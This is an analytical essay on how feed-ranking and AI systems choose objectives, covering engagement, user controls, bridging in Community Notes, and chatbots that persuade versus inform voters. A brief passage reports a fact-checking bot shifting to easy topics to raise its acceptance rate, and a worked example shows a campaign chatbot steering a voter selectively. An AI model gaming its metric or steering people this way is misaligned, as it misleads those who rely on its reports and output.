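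Moreish posts are often better posts too, so a more moreish feed can leave users better off. Suppose each increase of 0.1 in *p* also adds 0.04 to *v*. Starting from the first feed, welfare then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5, and falls to zero only when *p* reaches about 0.9. A platform that removed all moreish posts would leave this user worse off. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement gives users close to the best possible result.

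Cunningham's argument that companies really want retention still partly holds. The planning self decides whether to come back, so retention contains information that session length doesn't. But a user who gets 2 from each visit returns just as a user who gets 5 does, and the company learns of the loss only when somebody leaves. Users differ in what else they could be doing, so some would leave earlier than others, and a company with a long holdout would detect part of the damage.

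The model is theoretical, and its numbers are not based on data. It treats posts as independent draws from a fixed mix and leaves out how heavy use today may change what someone gets from the app next month, an effect central to economists' models of addiction. It also assumes that the planning self's preferences are the user's real ones. That is a reasonable starting point for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less so for someone who plans to watch documentaries, watches comedy instead and enjoys it.

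### Asking users and ranking by the answers

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they want. Because surveys yield so little data, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to find out when engagement can be trusted. A platform could ask users how much they meant to watch and compare the answer with what they watched. Suppose people want ten posts and view thirteen. If *p* is the chance that someone who has seen enough views another post, the average number of extra posts is *p*/(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 3 gives *p* = 0.75, and the company would then know that it is running the feed that is harder to stop viewing.

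But minimising regret alone would be a poor objective. Someone who never opens the app has no regrets about it, and in the example where compelling posts were also better posts, the best feed still gave the user one unwanted post per session.

The wording of the question also matters. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* describes research on how algorithm changes affected meaningfulness and well-being, which concluded that broad questions about sentiment were probably not a usable guide. Questions about specific experiences with content worked better, and had predictive power at Facebook and in outside studies of Twitter. In one experiment, a month away from Facebook changed the experiences people reported but not their attitudes to others. Hinge can ask an unusually good question because it can ask about the result its users came for. According to the Knight-Georgetown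 Institute, its "We Met" feature asks users about the dates they went on.

A group of academics and Meta employees planned to test survey-driven ranking on Facebook. WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*, written by team members before the experiment ran, describes the plan. For three months, the team would repeatedly ask paid volunteers about good experiences on Facebook, such as spending time with friends or getting useful advice, using an adapted version of an established scale of online social support. The team would then model how the sources and topics in each person's feed related to that person's answers over time. In a second run, the ranking would favour the posts predicted to lead to the best answers.

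The second run tests whether the model has learned more than correlations. In the first, someone who sees many posts from close friends may report more support simply because they have more close friends, and re-ranking can't change that. If the model has learned only patterns like this, using its forecasts to choose posts should do little to improve people's answers.

Meta funded the University of Toronto's management of the project but did not pay the outside researchers, who wrote key parts of the code that Meta would run. The contract guaranteed a scientific publication, which Meta could delay only over legitimate privacy or confidentiality concerns, and allowed the team to explain publicly if anyone stopped the project. Some organisations still declined to join, partly because they saw any collaboration with a large platform as public relations. As of December 2026, the team does not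 appear to have published results.

Even if the approach works, the people who write the survey questions will have chosen the objective, because they decide to ask users about social support. The team acknowledges this in a way, since it does not recommend that Meta adopt its particular survey and says that any survey measure could take its place.

### Giving users the controls

Sliders and similar tools would let the user make that decision. In the example of the quarrel and the holiday photo, likes had a weight of 1 and comments a weight of 15, and the quarrel ranked first. If the user could add a weight on "worth my time" without changing the others, the photo would rank above the quarrel once that weight passed 0.75.

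Researchers have built versions of this on top of X. *Alexandria* (2025) presents a browser extension that re-orders a user's feed in real time according to values they pick from a library and can then adjust. In an experiment with 257 American users, some had the whole library and others had only one list of values. These lists ranged from the six needs in Maslow's hierarchy to the 32 values in Rokeach's survey. In a separate qualitative study, users preferred the full library. Participants in the experiment had ten minutes to try the tool, which is enough to find out how people explore such a control but not whether they would still adjust it months later.

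*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses a questionnaire about participants' values to set the weights, so they don't have to choose the weights themselves. Participants then see two feeds side by side, both built from posts in their own For You timeline, one in X's engagement order and the other ranked by value. They say which one reflects a value they hold strongly. This tests whether people can recognise their own values in a feed, which is easier to show than that they would rather use it.

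Users could type what they want to see instead of answering a questionnaire. A language model can score each post against a request such as "less politics, more gardening", and the ranking system can add that score to the post's total. The effect depends on how much weight the company gives the request relative to predicted engagement.

Outside suppliers can avoid that dependence. The social network Bluesky lets other people provide feeds, so users can choose one made by a company, a hobbyist or a university. The Knight-Georgetown Institute lists several tools for making them. SkyFeed offers six ways to order posts, Graze Social has a public marketplace of feed definitions, and Flipboard's Surf, still in a test version, mixes sources from several networks. Northwestern University (2026) describes a study in which researchers ran three feeds of their own on Bluesky for eight weeks during the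 2024 US presidential election and randomly assigned partisan users to them.

Third-party feeds also weaken the argument that a less engaging feed sends people to a rival. A user who dislikes a Graze feed, perhaps because its maker has packed it with ads, can drop it and keep their account and the people they follow. But an independent supplier does not necessarily aim at users' considered judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues note that even a well-meaning browser plug-in would have to favour engagement if it had only the user's activity to go on. One of the three feeds in the Bluesky study was deliberately designed to favour engagement, as a stand-in for the ranking on X and Meta's platforms.

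### What "not interested" does on TikTok

The most familiar control is a button for saying you don't want more of something. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's version using automated accounts on its mobile app. They found a way to copy one account's viewing history onto several new accounts, so that all of them started from the same position and the researchers could vary only what each did next.

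The researchers first trained accounts on a topic by searching for it and then watching every relevant video in the next 200. By the end, the chosen topic made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and for sports betting, and 38% for fitness. An account that skipped every video saw 8.5% cooking and 1.5% each of sports betting and fitness. They then copied a cooking account and varied how the copies responded to cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them, and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not Interested". That last share was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account with no history of liking cooking.

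The "Not Interested" button works, at least while someone keeps pressing it. Across fifteen runs on the three topics, it worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the rest. But the topic could return when accounts that had shown disinterest for 200 videos began watching it again. After skipping, it came back in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five sports betting runs. It also came back after "Not Interested", but less often.

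Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind, in which case the feed is responding as it should. Someone who starts watching diet videos again may still be trying to avoid them and have given in. TikTok receives the same viewing record in both cases, which is the problem Kleinberg and colleagues describe. An explicit "no" is the only evidence that could distinguish the two, because it records what the user's planning self wants, and a system that lets later viewing override it discards that evidence.

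The European Commission raised a similar objection in its preliminary findings of November 2026, saying that TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time priority over users' explicit preferences, according to Qazinform's *TikTok accused of trapping users in harmful content loops* (2026). The audit supports a narrower claim, because the "Not Interested" button outweighed viewing time on the videos that accounts marked. Those accounts watched each unwanted video before marking it, and their feeds still changed sharply. Viewing time became the stronger influence again after they stopped pressing the button.

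### Why so few people use the tools

Anyone who wants users to set their own objective has to explain why they so rarely do so when they can. The Knight-Georgetown Institute concedes that people underuse the existing controls. Internal Meta documents disclosed in court show that only 1.1% of teenage users used the company's daily time limit, according to The Indian Express. The National Law Review reports that 1.8% used "Take a Break", which Adam Mosseri, now head of Instagram, had publicly promoted. An economist who trusts revealed preference would say that most teenagers could have used these tools and chose not to.

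The usual reply is that the figures reflect the design of the menus. TikTok users reach "Not Interested" by opening the share menu or by pressing and holding the video, and Kaplan and colleagues doubt that everyone knows it is there. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission objects to TikTok's time tools because users can easily dismiss them and because parental controls take time and skill to set up. Carolina Rossini, a public policy professor quoted by The Indian Express, distinguishes a safety tool that a teenager has to find from a limit built into the product.

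The two-selves model gives another reason to let users set limits at sign-up or before opening the app. The planning self makes the choice then, whereas a reminder in the middle of a session appears when the impulsive self is most likely to be in charge. The institute recommends offering controls at sign-up or after a major update, and letting people mute a whole topic, such as weight loss, as well as a single post.

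The model also gives some idea of who would gain from a break. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder that has no value or pull of its own and does not change the user's interest in the feed. In the feed where *p* was 0.833 and a visit was worth nothing, the reminders raise welfare from zero to about 0.9 and shorten the session from 15 items to 14. In the starting feed, where the user had no unwanted tail, they reduce welfare from 5 to 3.9. An optional tool that few people use could therefore still be valuable if those people are the ones who benefit, but the 1.8% figure does not show who they were.

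Uptake of non-personalised feeds may also be low because they are a poor alternative. TikTok announced its version in August 2023 to comply with the EU's Digital Services Act. Tubefilter (2023) explained that users who opted in would see videos popular in their area and others from accounts they follow. Neither this feed nor the default one offers personal recommendations aimed at what users would choose on reflection, so we can infer little about whether users would turn down such a feed from their turning down the non-personalised one.

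The argument about defaults also creates a problem for the case it supports. If most people keep the default, whoever sets it chooses the objective for nearly everyone, and sliders mainly serve a committed minority. Companies can still design the default to reflect users' considered judgement, as YouTube tries to do by predicting star ratings for viewers who never gave any. But the company then consults only a sample of users, and it decides what to ask them and how much their answers count. Others can also impose the default. Under Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states, a two-hour daily limit will apply to under-18s unless a parent changes it.

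## The case for objectives that serve the public

Ranking a feed by what its users say they want still leaves out people who don't use it, such as the Polish voter with no Facebook account. Suppose a man spends an hour each evening on posts that mock the party he votes against, and would tell the company that the time was well spent. His neighbours who support that party have to live with how the posts change his opinion of them, but neither his clicks nor his survey answers would show that harm.

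Some critics therefore want part of a ranking system's objective to cover its effects on people other than the user, and want the public to have a say in choosing that part. These effects include hostility between groups and a badly informed electorate. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, so each voter has little reason to work at being well informed, yet everyone lives under the government that results. Children are a different case because they are users themselves, but their clicks are a poor guide to their interests. Few parents would think a feed was right to show a nine-year-old something just because she kept watching.

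In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) argue that systems which reward whoever attracts attention may have a "bias toward division", because inflammatory posts crowd out those that try to speak to both sides. Economists would call this harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction, and one remedy is to subsidise the opposite behaviour.

Ovadya and Thorburn note that affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, has risen in many countries as digital media spread, but that researchers dispute how far digital media caused the rise. *Algorithms and democracy* (Räsänen, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which half of young respondents reported disappointment, fear, anger or sadness when they came across political and social discussion on social media. The survey shows how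 the discussion makes readers feel, but gives little evidence about whether ranking made it worse. If ranking did, a company's A/B tests could miss the change, as Facebook's could in Poland.

### Turning a public goal into a score

No post carries a figure for "less hostility", so this goal needs a proxy too. One option is to train a model to recognise hostile posts, but then somebody has to write down what counts as hostile. Bridging avoids part of that problem by looking at who approves of a post. Its aim, for Ovadya and Thorburn, is more understanding and trust across divides, which does not require people to agree. A simple version for a feed has four steps:

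1. The company uses past likes or ratings to work out which users tend to approve of the same things. On political topics this often reveals two camps.
2. For each new post, a model predicts how likely people in each camp are to approve of it.
3. The post gets a high bridging score only if both predictions are high. Taking the lower of the two is one way to do this.
4. The ranking system adds the bridging score to its formula, with a weight that staff choose.

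Suppose 40% of left-wing users and 2% of right-wing users would like a post attacking a politician, while 15% and 12% respectively would like a report on a flood rescue. If the two groups are the same size, 21% of all users would like the attack and 13.5% the rescue report, so a ranking by likes puts the attack first. A ranking by the lower of each post's two group figures puts the rescue report first, with 12% against 2%.

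Giving more weight to bridging means giving less to engagement, but Ovadya and Thorburn say it is an open question how much a company would lose. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that a news article both Republicans and Democrats rate well is probably better for society than one that only one party likes. Researchers have since tested feeds based on similar ideas in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. *Community by Design* (2025) proposes a variant that would look for bridges within each of a user's communities, across divides that persist from topic to topic, and give more weight to the communities the user cares about most.

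### How Community Notes picks its notes

The largest working example of bridging is Community Notes on X, which selects which corrections to show and doesn't change the order of the feed. Volunteers write notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Until February 2022, a note appeared under the post if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Raters tended to favour notes by people on their own side, so a determined group could get its own notes shown.

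Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by staff of what was then Twitter, describe the replacement. It predicts every rating with one formula, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency of raters to say "helpful", and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The positions of the rater and the note on a line between two opposed viewpoints are *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ. When both are on the same side, their product is positive and raises the prediction. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint. X shows a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings.

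The system finds the positions that best explain the ratings, without using labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It does this by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty on *i*ₙ is five times the penalty on *f*ₙ (0.15 against 0.03), so the model attributes a rating to viewpoint where it can.

The table gives the solution for four invented notes, assuming that *μ* is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and left-wing raters sit at −1 and right-wing raters at +1.

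| Ratings | Share "helpful" | *f*ₙ | *i*ₙ | Old rule | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 left-wing raters for, 1 right-wing rater against | 90% | −0.51 | 0.29 | Shown | Not shown |
| 99 left-wing raters for, 1 right-wing rater against | 99% | −0.51 | 0.29 | Shown | Not shown |
| 10 left-wing raters for, no right-wing raters | 100% | −0.67 | 0.13 | Shown | Not shown |
| 4 of 5 left-wing and 4 of 5 right-wing raters for | 80% | 0 | 0.59 | Not shown | Shown |

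For the first note, the model predicts a rating of about 1 from the left and about 0 from the right. Ninety more supporters on the left make no difference, because the model already predicted their approval. With no right-wing raters, it is impossible to tell from the ratings whether the note is good or merely left-wing, and the heavier penalty on *i*ₙ pushes the model towards the second explanation. The last note has the smallest share of "helpful" ratings, but the model predicts a rating of about 0.79 from each side.

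The real system adds several safeguards. The 2022 version counted only notes with at least five ratings and raters who had given at least ten. It also ignored people whose early ratings matched the eventual outcome less than 66% of the time, and authors whose own notes did badly. These filters removed about half of the raters.

### What the notes achieve

Twitter's staff tested the new method with surveys in which some users saw a misleading tweet alone and others saw it with a note. In December 2021, notes chosen by the new method made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The team used that survey to pick its algorithm, so the 41% probably overstates the effect. In a fresh survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. Republicans also found the notes chosen by the new method about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives,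 and Democrats about three. When Twitter showed notes to a random group of users during normal use, they were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

The rule may also have changed how the volunteers behaved. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the switch. Volunteers divided less neatly into two opposing blocs afterwards, and a score for that division fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 0.32 to 0.39. Independent evaluators rated a sample of later notes as more helpful, but the sample had only 160 notes, so the difference could be due to chance. Other things on the platform changed at the same time, and Bertani and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the switch caused these differences.

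Community Notes lose much of their benefit because they appear late. A note appears on average 26 hours after the post, according to earlier research that Bertani and colleagues cite, while posts collect half their reposts in about six hours. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated that a note cuts reposts by 46.1% after it appears, but by only 11.6% over the post's whole life.

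### Where bridging fails

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found that X had published 10.85% of the 2.33 million notes they analysed. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams, 9.0% for Covid and vaccines, 7.4% for elections and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. People on both sides recognise a scam, but they often disagree about what is misleading in an election. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, studied 13 countries and concluded that the low publication rate on polarising topics follows from the rule for publishing notes.

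The rule that stops one side from pushing through a bad note on X also lets one side block a good one, as happened during the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026. Posts on X alleged that the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update, and one of these posts drew 4.6 million views. The Associated Press's automated feed had loaded the candidates in two batches a minute apart, and Pratt had received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. The county's data was public, and a US attorney appointed under Trump called the claim false. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026), an article by the researcher Renée DiResta in the newsletter Agents of Influence, reports that volunteers and AI accounts submitted more than 50 notes correcting the claim and none appeared. The notes had plenty of ratings,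 but the raters split by party.

The same pattern held for the midterms in November. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, checked 189 posts repeating election claims it had found false and saw a note on 13, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026).

Low acceptance may also discourage volunteers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that people write more notes after X publishes one of theirs, and that the share of notes published, about 10%, was falling. X also restricts writers, human or AI, who get too few notes accepted. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (Agents of Influence), DiResta describes how her bot, built to write notes on election rumours, took up health questions to improve its record and did well with subjects such as the causes of body odour. The acceptance rate has become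 a target, which draws effort away from the disputes where a correction matters most.

Cheating is a risk too. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a simulation in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

### Laws and citizens' assemblies

Even a good bridging rule doesn't settle who decides whether to use it and how much weight it gets. Democracies usually decide such questions by law. Voters elect a parliament, the parliament sets the rule, and the company has to obey it, as X does with Brazilian electoral law. But laws are slow, and elections involve many other issues, so a vote is weak evidence of what people want from a feed.

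Citizens' assemblies try to fill that gap. Organisers pick members at random, as courts do for juries, and give them time to hear experts and debate before making recommendations. Ireland used one on abortion law. In Canada, an assembly of 42 people spent more than 40 hours considering how to deal with false information and harmful speech online (The Tyee, 2026). They agreed on 43 recommendations, including that platforms should owe users a duty of care and answer to a federal Digital Safety Commission.

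Other assemblies have also gone beyond feeds. *Making media fit for the future* (Mehr Demokratie, 2026) reports that a citizens' forum in the German state of Baden-Württemberg made 44 recommendations, including a social media ban for children up to the age of ten, and gave them to the president of the state parliament in January 2026. A Swiss assembly of 40 people wrote 20 proposals on AI over four days. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, also reports a survey in which 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, while under 2% trusted social media companies to do so. None of these assemblies could bind companies, and governments were free to ignore their advice.

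The members of a 42-person assembly can weigh evidence in a way that poll respondents can't, but the group is small enough that the result can depend on who is drawn, and the organisers choose the experts and the question. An assembly is better suited to deciding whether a platform should penalise hostility than to choosing between weights of 5 and 15.

### Consultations run by companies

Meta has piloted its own assemblies. The Behavioural Insights Team, the consultancy that ran them, wrote that participants produced a shortlist of options, which Meta could refine and test. Participants therefore had no power to require a change. The consultancy thought the process could complement the work of executives and regulators.

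OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared the answers with its Model Spec, which sets out the behaviour it wants. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that respondents largely agreed with the document and that the company made some changes where they did not. OpenAI wrote the document, ran the survey and decided which disagreements to act on. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a later prototype that records the reasons behind people's preferences as explicit scoring criteria, which are easier to inspect than the millions of numbers in an ordinary reward model.

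Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, went furthest in letting the public write an AI model's principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the company's researchers collected statements from the public through Polis, an online tool where participants propose statements and vote on each other's. They turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles, trained a model to follow it, and compared that model with one trained on a standard constitution. This was a research project, and Anthropic still decided which principles its commercial models would follow.

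*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants favour govern everyone. Polis, which sorts voters into clusters, can partly address this by favouring statements that win agreement across clusters, another form of bridging. But a minority too small or too scattered to form a cluster would still have no protection.

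### Who defines "prosocial"

Critics of public-interest ranking say that words such as "prosocial" and "healthy" contain an unstated value judgement, and that whoever defines them will be steering society. When Hendrix asked Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, about the charge of social engineering, Iyer answered that declining to choose is also a choice, and that nothing makes engagement the natural way to rank political posts. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the current formula is neutral, but it does not show that any particular replacement would be better.

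Defenders of bridging add that users, not the company, judge the content of a post, but the company's staff still decide which disagreements count. X's model places everyone on a single line, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as left against right. Adding a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press, improved the model's predictions of ratings not used to fit it. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most. No formula can determine whether to require agreement on both lines, which would be stricter than the present rule, or on either, which would be looser.

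Broad approval can also be the wrong test. An anti-slavery pamphlet in 1850 America would have scored very badly on bridging. Ovadya and Thorburn say they want to improve conflict rather than remove it, but a rule that rewards what both camps already like will tend to hold back a minority whose cause is just but unpopular. This is a reason to give bridging moderate weight among several objectives, and to leave people free to follow whom they like.

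### Whether the state should set the goal

Another objection is that feeds have public effects but government should not act on them. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Purnell (2026) argues that Community Notes exists because American law left companies alone. He credits strong free-speech protection, federal restraint in regulating moderation, and Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He thinks keeping those conditions is the most useful thing policymakers can do.

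A real danger is that a government with the power to order platforms to promote "social cohesion" could use it against protesters. If the TikTok employee who spoke to the BBC was right that managers put politicians' cases first to avoid regulation, the government need not even pass a law. DiResta gives an American example. In 2020 a federal agency led by Chris Krebs ran a website that corrected false election rumours, and she writes that Trump fired him and later had him investigated for it.

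Purnell's history is less decisive than it looks. Legal restraint allowed Twitter to build Community Notes, but it also allowed Facebook to keep its formula despite its own researchers' warnings. A company that adopts a bridging rule voluntarily can also drop it.

One reply is that the state should regulate harm and let companies choose their own goals. Under a duty of care like the one the Canadian assembly proposed, a company could still aim for viewing time or subscriptions, but it would have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and show a regulator what it had done. The EU's Digital Services Act is broadly similar. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. Under this approach, the state would not write a ranking formula, and a company that found a cheaper way to reduce the harm could use it.

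How well this protects speech depends on the harm being regulated. A regulator can check whether a feed sends a 12-year-old notifications at 2 a.m., or keeps showing her diet videos after she has pressed "Not Interested", without judging whether any post is true or which party it helps. Hostility is harder to regulate, because somebody has to distinguish contempt from fierce criticism. A duty to keep voters well informed would be the most dangerous, because a regulator could enforce it only by ruling on disputes such as the Los Angeles count, and the next government could use the same power to rule the other way.

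## Persuading voters or informing them

Campaigns, broadcasters and AI companies can choose between persuading voters and informing them without waiting for a regulator. A survey can show which one a system does.

### Measuring each objective

Researchers measure persuasion by asking voters, before and after a conversation, to rate their choice from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain to vote for the sponsor's candidate. As in a campaign's message tests, a random control group answers the same questions, in this case after a conversation unrelated to the election.

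persuasion = average change after the conversation − average change in the control group

A quiz can measure education, using the same formula with correct answers in place of ratings. Another measure is how well voters' choices match the values they stated beforehand. For each candidate,

agreement = Σ *w*(1 − |*v* − *c*|) / Σ *w*

where *v* is the voter's position on an issue, *c* is the candidate's, both run from 0 to 1, and *w* is how much the voter cares about the issue. Education has succeeded on this measure if more voters end up choosing the candidate they agree with most.

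In an invented election for mayor, Reyes would cut bus routes and freeze property tax, while Holt would keep the routes and raise the tax. Dana, a voter, wants to keep the routes and freeze the tax, and cares equally about both, so her agreement with each candidate is 0.5. She starts at 50 and can answer two of five questions about the candidates' plans.

Dana first talks to a chatbot run by the Reyes campaign and mentions that her mother depends on the number 12 bus. The chatbot tells her that Reyes grew up taking the bus with her grandmother, asks how her mother is managing, and says that people like her are the reason Reyes is running. All of this is true, and none of it mentions the cuts. Had she gone to the city library's chatbot instead, it would have asked what mattered to her and set out both plans, with their costs and the main objections to each. If opinions and quiz scores in the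 control group stay the same, the results are:

| | Campaign's chatbot | Library's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's rating (100 = certain to vote for Reyes) | 50 → 62 | 50 → 50 |
| Correct answers out of five | 2 → 2 | 2 → 5 |
| Persuasion towards Reyes | 12 | 0 |
| Education | 0 | 3 |

The library's conversation leaves Dana as undecided as before, but she now knows that each candidate offers one of the two things she wants. If Holt had paid for the campaign's conversation by mistake, its persuasion score would be −12. Its education score would still be zero, because that score does not depend on the sponsor.

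Dana's neighbour wants the same two things but cares three times as much about buses, so his agreement is 0.75 with Holt and 0.25 with Reyes. If the campaign's chatbot persuades him to vote for Reyes, the campaign counts that as a success, even though he agrees more with Holt. The library's chatbot might lead him to choose Holt and a voter who cares more about tax to choose Reyes. If equal numbers of voters move each way by the same amount, the library chatbot's persuasion score is zero, even if many people have changed their minds.

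The match measure covers only the issues on the list. The neighbour might prefer Reyes because he thinks Holt is incompetent, and the formula would wrongly count that as a mistake. Researchers also have to record people's values before the conversation, or a chatbot could improve the match by persuading voters to change their values.

### The campaigner's case

Campaigners see nothing wrong with the first conversation, because campaigns exist to advocate. A defence lawyer has no duty to present the prosecution's case, since the prosecutor will do that and the jury will hear both. Likewise, Holt can publicise whatever Reyes leaves out, for example by putting the route cuts on a poster at the number 12 bus stop.

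Opponents answered each other in the 2026 Texas Senate race. The Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a monologue that the real Talarico never gave. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Talarico publicly replied that his opponents were lying. He also ended his own ads with the line "Made by humans, not A.I.", according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Talarico won, although nobody can say how much his replies contributed.

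Campaigners add that voters are adults who know that a leaflet with a candidate's face on it favours that candidate, and discount its claims. A rule against persuasion would also give whoever enforced it power over every campaign.

Cheap AI tools may help newcomers too. Digiday's *How AI shaped the 2024 election* (2024) describes how the consultancy Blue Dot used AI to produce material for a $20,000 social media campaign by Kiana Fields, a first-time candidate for Kentucky's state senate. Blue Dot's chief executive, Taylor Coots, said that wealthy candidates can more easily pay for digital experts. But well-funded groups can buy the same tools and pay to show the material to far more people.

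### When the other side can't reply

People who want AI to inform voters can accept all of this for posters and television ads. They object to it in private conversations, where nobody on the opposing side knows what the voter has heard.

Meta's advertising rules rely on the idea that opponents should get a chance to answer. Meta (2026) blocks new political ads in the last week of a US campaign because there may not be enough time to contest new claims, and it keeps political ads in a public library for seven years. Dana's conversation with the Reyes chatbot isn't added to any library. Holt never learns what the chatbot told her, so he can't answer its claims at any point in the campaign.

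Human canvassers also talk to voters in private, but they get tired and cost money. If they think a line is unfair, they sometimes tell a reporter or refuse to repeat it. A chatbot can answer Dana's tenth objection at midnight for almost nothing. It can talk to her about buses and to her landlord about the tax freeze, and neither will hear what it told the other.

Voters can discount an advocate only if they know they are dealing with one. Someone who uses a general chatbot for recipes and homework has no reason to suspect that its answer about the mayoral race serves a candidate. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) considers it less obvious that ordinary users work through their voting decisions with chatbots, but notes evidence that chatbots could influence them if they did.

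A campaign can solve part of the problem by saying at the start whose chatbot it is. That lets Dana discount what she hears, but it doesn't let Holt answer it. The campaign could also publish the chatbot's instructions and let reporters and opponents question it, but they would still struggle to check answers adapted to a particular voter's profile.

### When true facts steer

Persuading and informing are easy to separate in Dana's case because the campaign's chatbot taught her nothing. But true information also persuades, and a persuader can choose which true information to give.

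Suppose a quiz covers ten facts, five that help Reyes and five that help Holt. In a ten-minute conversation, one chatbot teaches Dana all five facts that help Reyes. Another spends longer on context, so it teaches her only two from each side. The total gains are five and four, so the one-sided chatbot gets the higher score. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the gains for each side separately, as 5 and 0 for the first chatbot and 2 and 2 for the second.

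Equal numbers aren't always fair either. If a court had convicted Holt of taking bribes from a bus company, an honest account of the election would move many voters to Reyes. A system trained to leave every voter at 50 would have to hide the conviction or bury it under trivia. A system meant to inform people therefore shouldn't be required to have a persuasion score of zero. A better test is for developers to swap the names and check whether the system mentions the conviction just as prominently when Reyes is the one convicted.

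Anthropic tests for a related kind of balance. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Claude should help people reach their own conclusions rather than steer them. The evaluation uses prompts expressing views from across the political spectrum, and a model scores badly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Even-handed answers to partisan prompts are a good sign, but they don't show which facts the model would choose if Dana simply asked about the candidates.

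Refusing to talk about politics does not necessarily let a chatbot avoid the problem either. Bernard reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both count some refusals against a model when they measure bias, and he questions why a refusal should count as bias.

An ad can also present true and false material at once. According to the fact-checkers at PolitiFact, one ad about Talarico used his real posts on X but fabricated the clips of him reading them aloud. Viewers' scores on a quiz about what he had written might suggest that the ad educated them, even though it also showed them footage of something he never did.

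### What campaigns test for

Many campaigns don't measure persuasion either. *3 Steps to Smarter Political Advertising*, a consultant's article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, describes an agency that used AI to produce 400 ads for more than 100 candidates in three states. The agency compared ads written by people, ads written by AI, and ads that AI wrote and people edited. The edited ads did best, with higher engagement rates and a lower cost per showing. Neither figure measures whether the ads changed anyone's mind.

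Supporters click on a candidate's ads more readily than anyone else. Suppose 10,000 people see each of two ads. The first gets 300 clicks, 270 from people who already back the candidate and 30 from undecided voters. The second gets 100 clicks, 60 of them from undecided voters. A campaign that compares the ads by total clicks would pick the first, although the second got a response from twice as many undecided voters. That may be the right choice if the campaign wants donations, but clicks are a bad proxy if it wants to change votes.

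A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants found that most of its members' firms already use AI regularly, and more than 40% of members expect it to transform their profession. The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), which reports the survey, describes campaign professionals as focused on efficiency. One progressive group, Tech for Campaigns, says AI cut the time it spent drafting fundraising messages by a third. If a campaign measures only speed and clicks, AI can improve both without winning the campaign more votes.

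### How ad platforms choose the voters

After a campaign has chosen its ad and its audience, the platform still decides who in that audience sees it. Meta runs an auction for each space in a user's feed, and roughly ranks the competing ads by

value = advertiser's bid × predicted probability of the response it wants + a score for ad quality

Suppose Reyes bids $1 per click and the quality scores are equal. The platform predicts a 3% chance that a Reyes supporter will click and a 1% chance that a Holt supporter will, so showing the ad is worth 3 cents for the Reyes supporter and 1 cent for the Holt supporter. If a shoe shop's ad is worth 2 cents for either of them, the Reyes supporter sees the political ad and the Holt supporter sees the shoe ad. Reyes would have to bid more than $2 per click to reach the Holt supporter.

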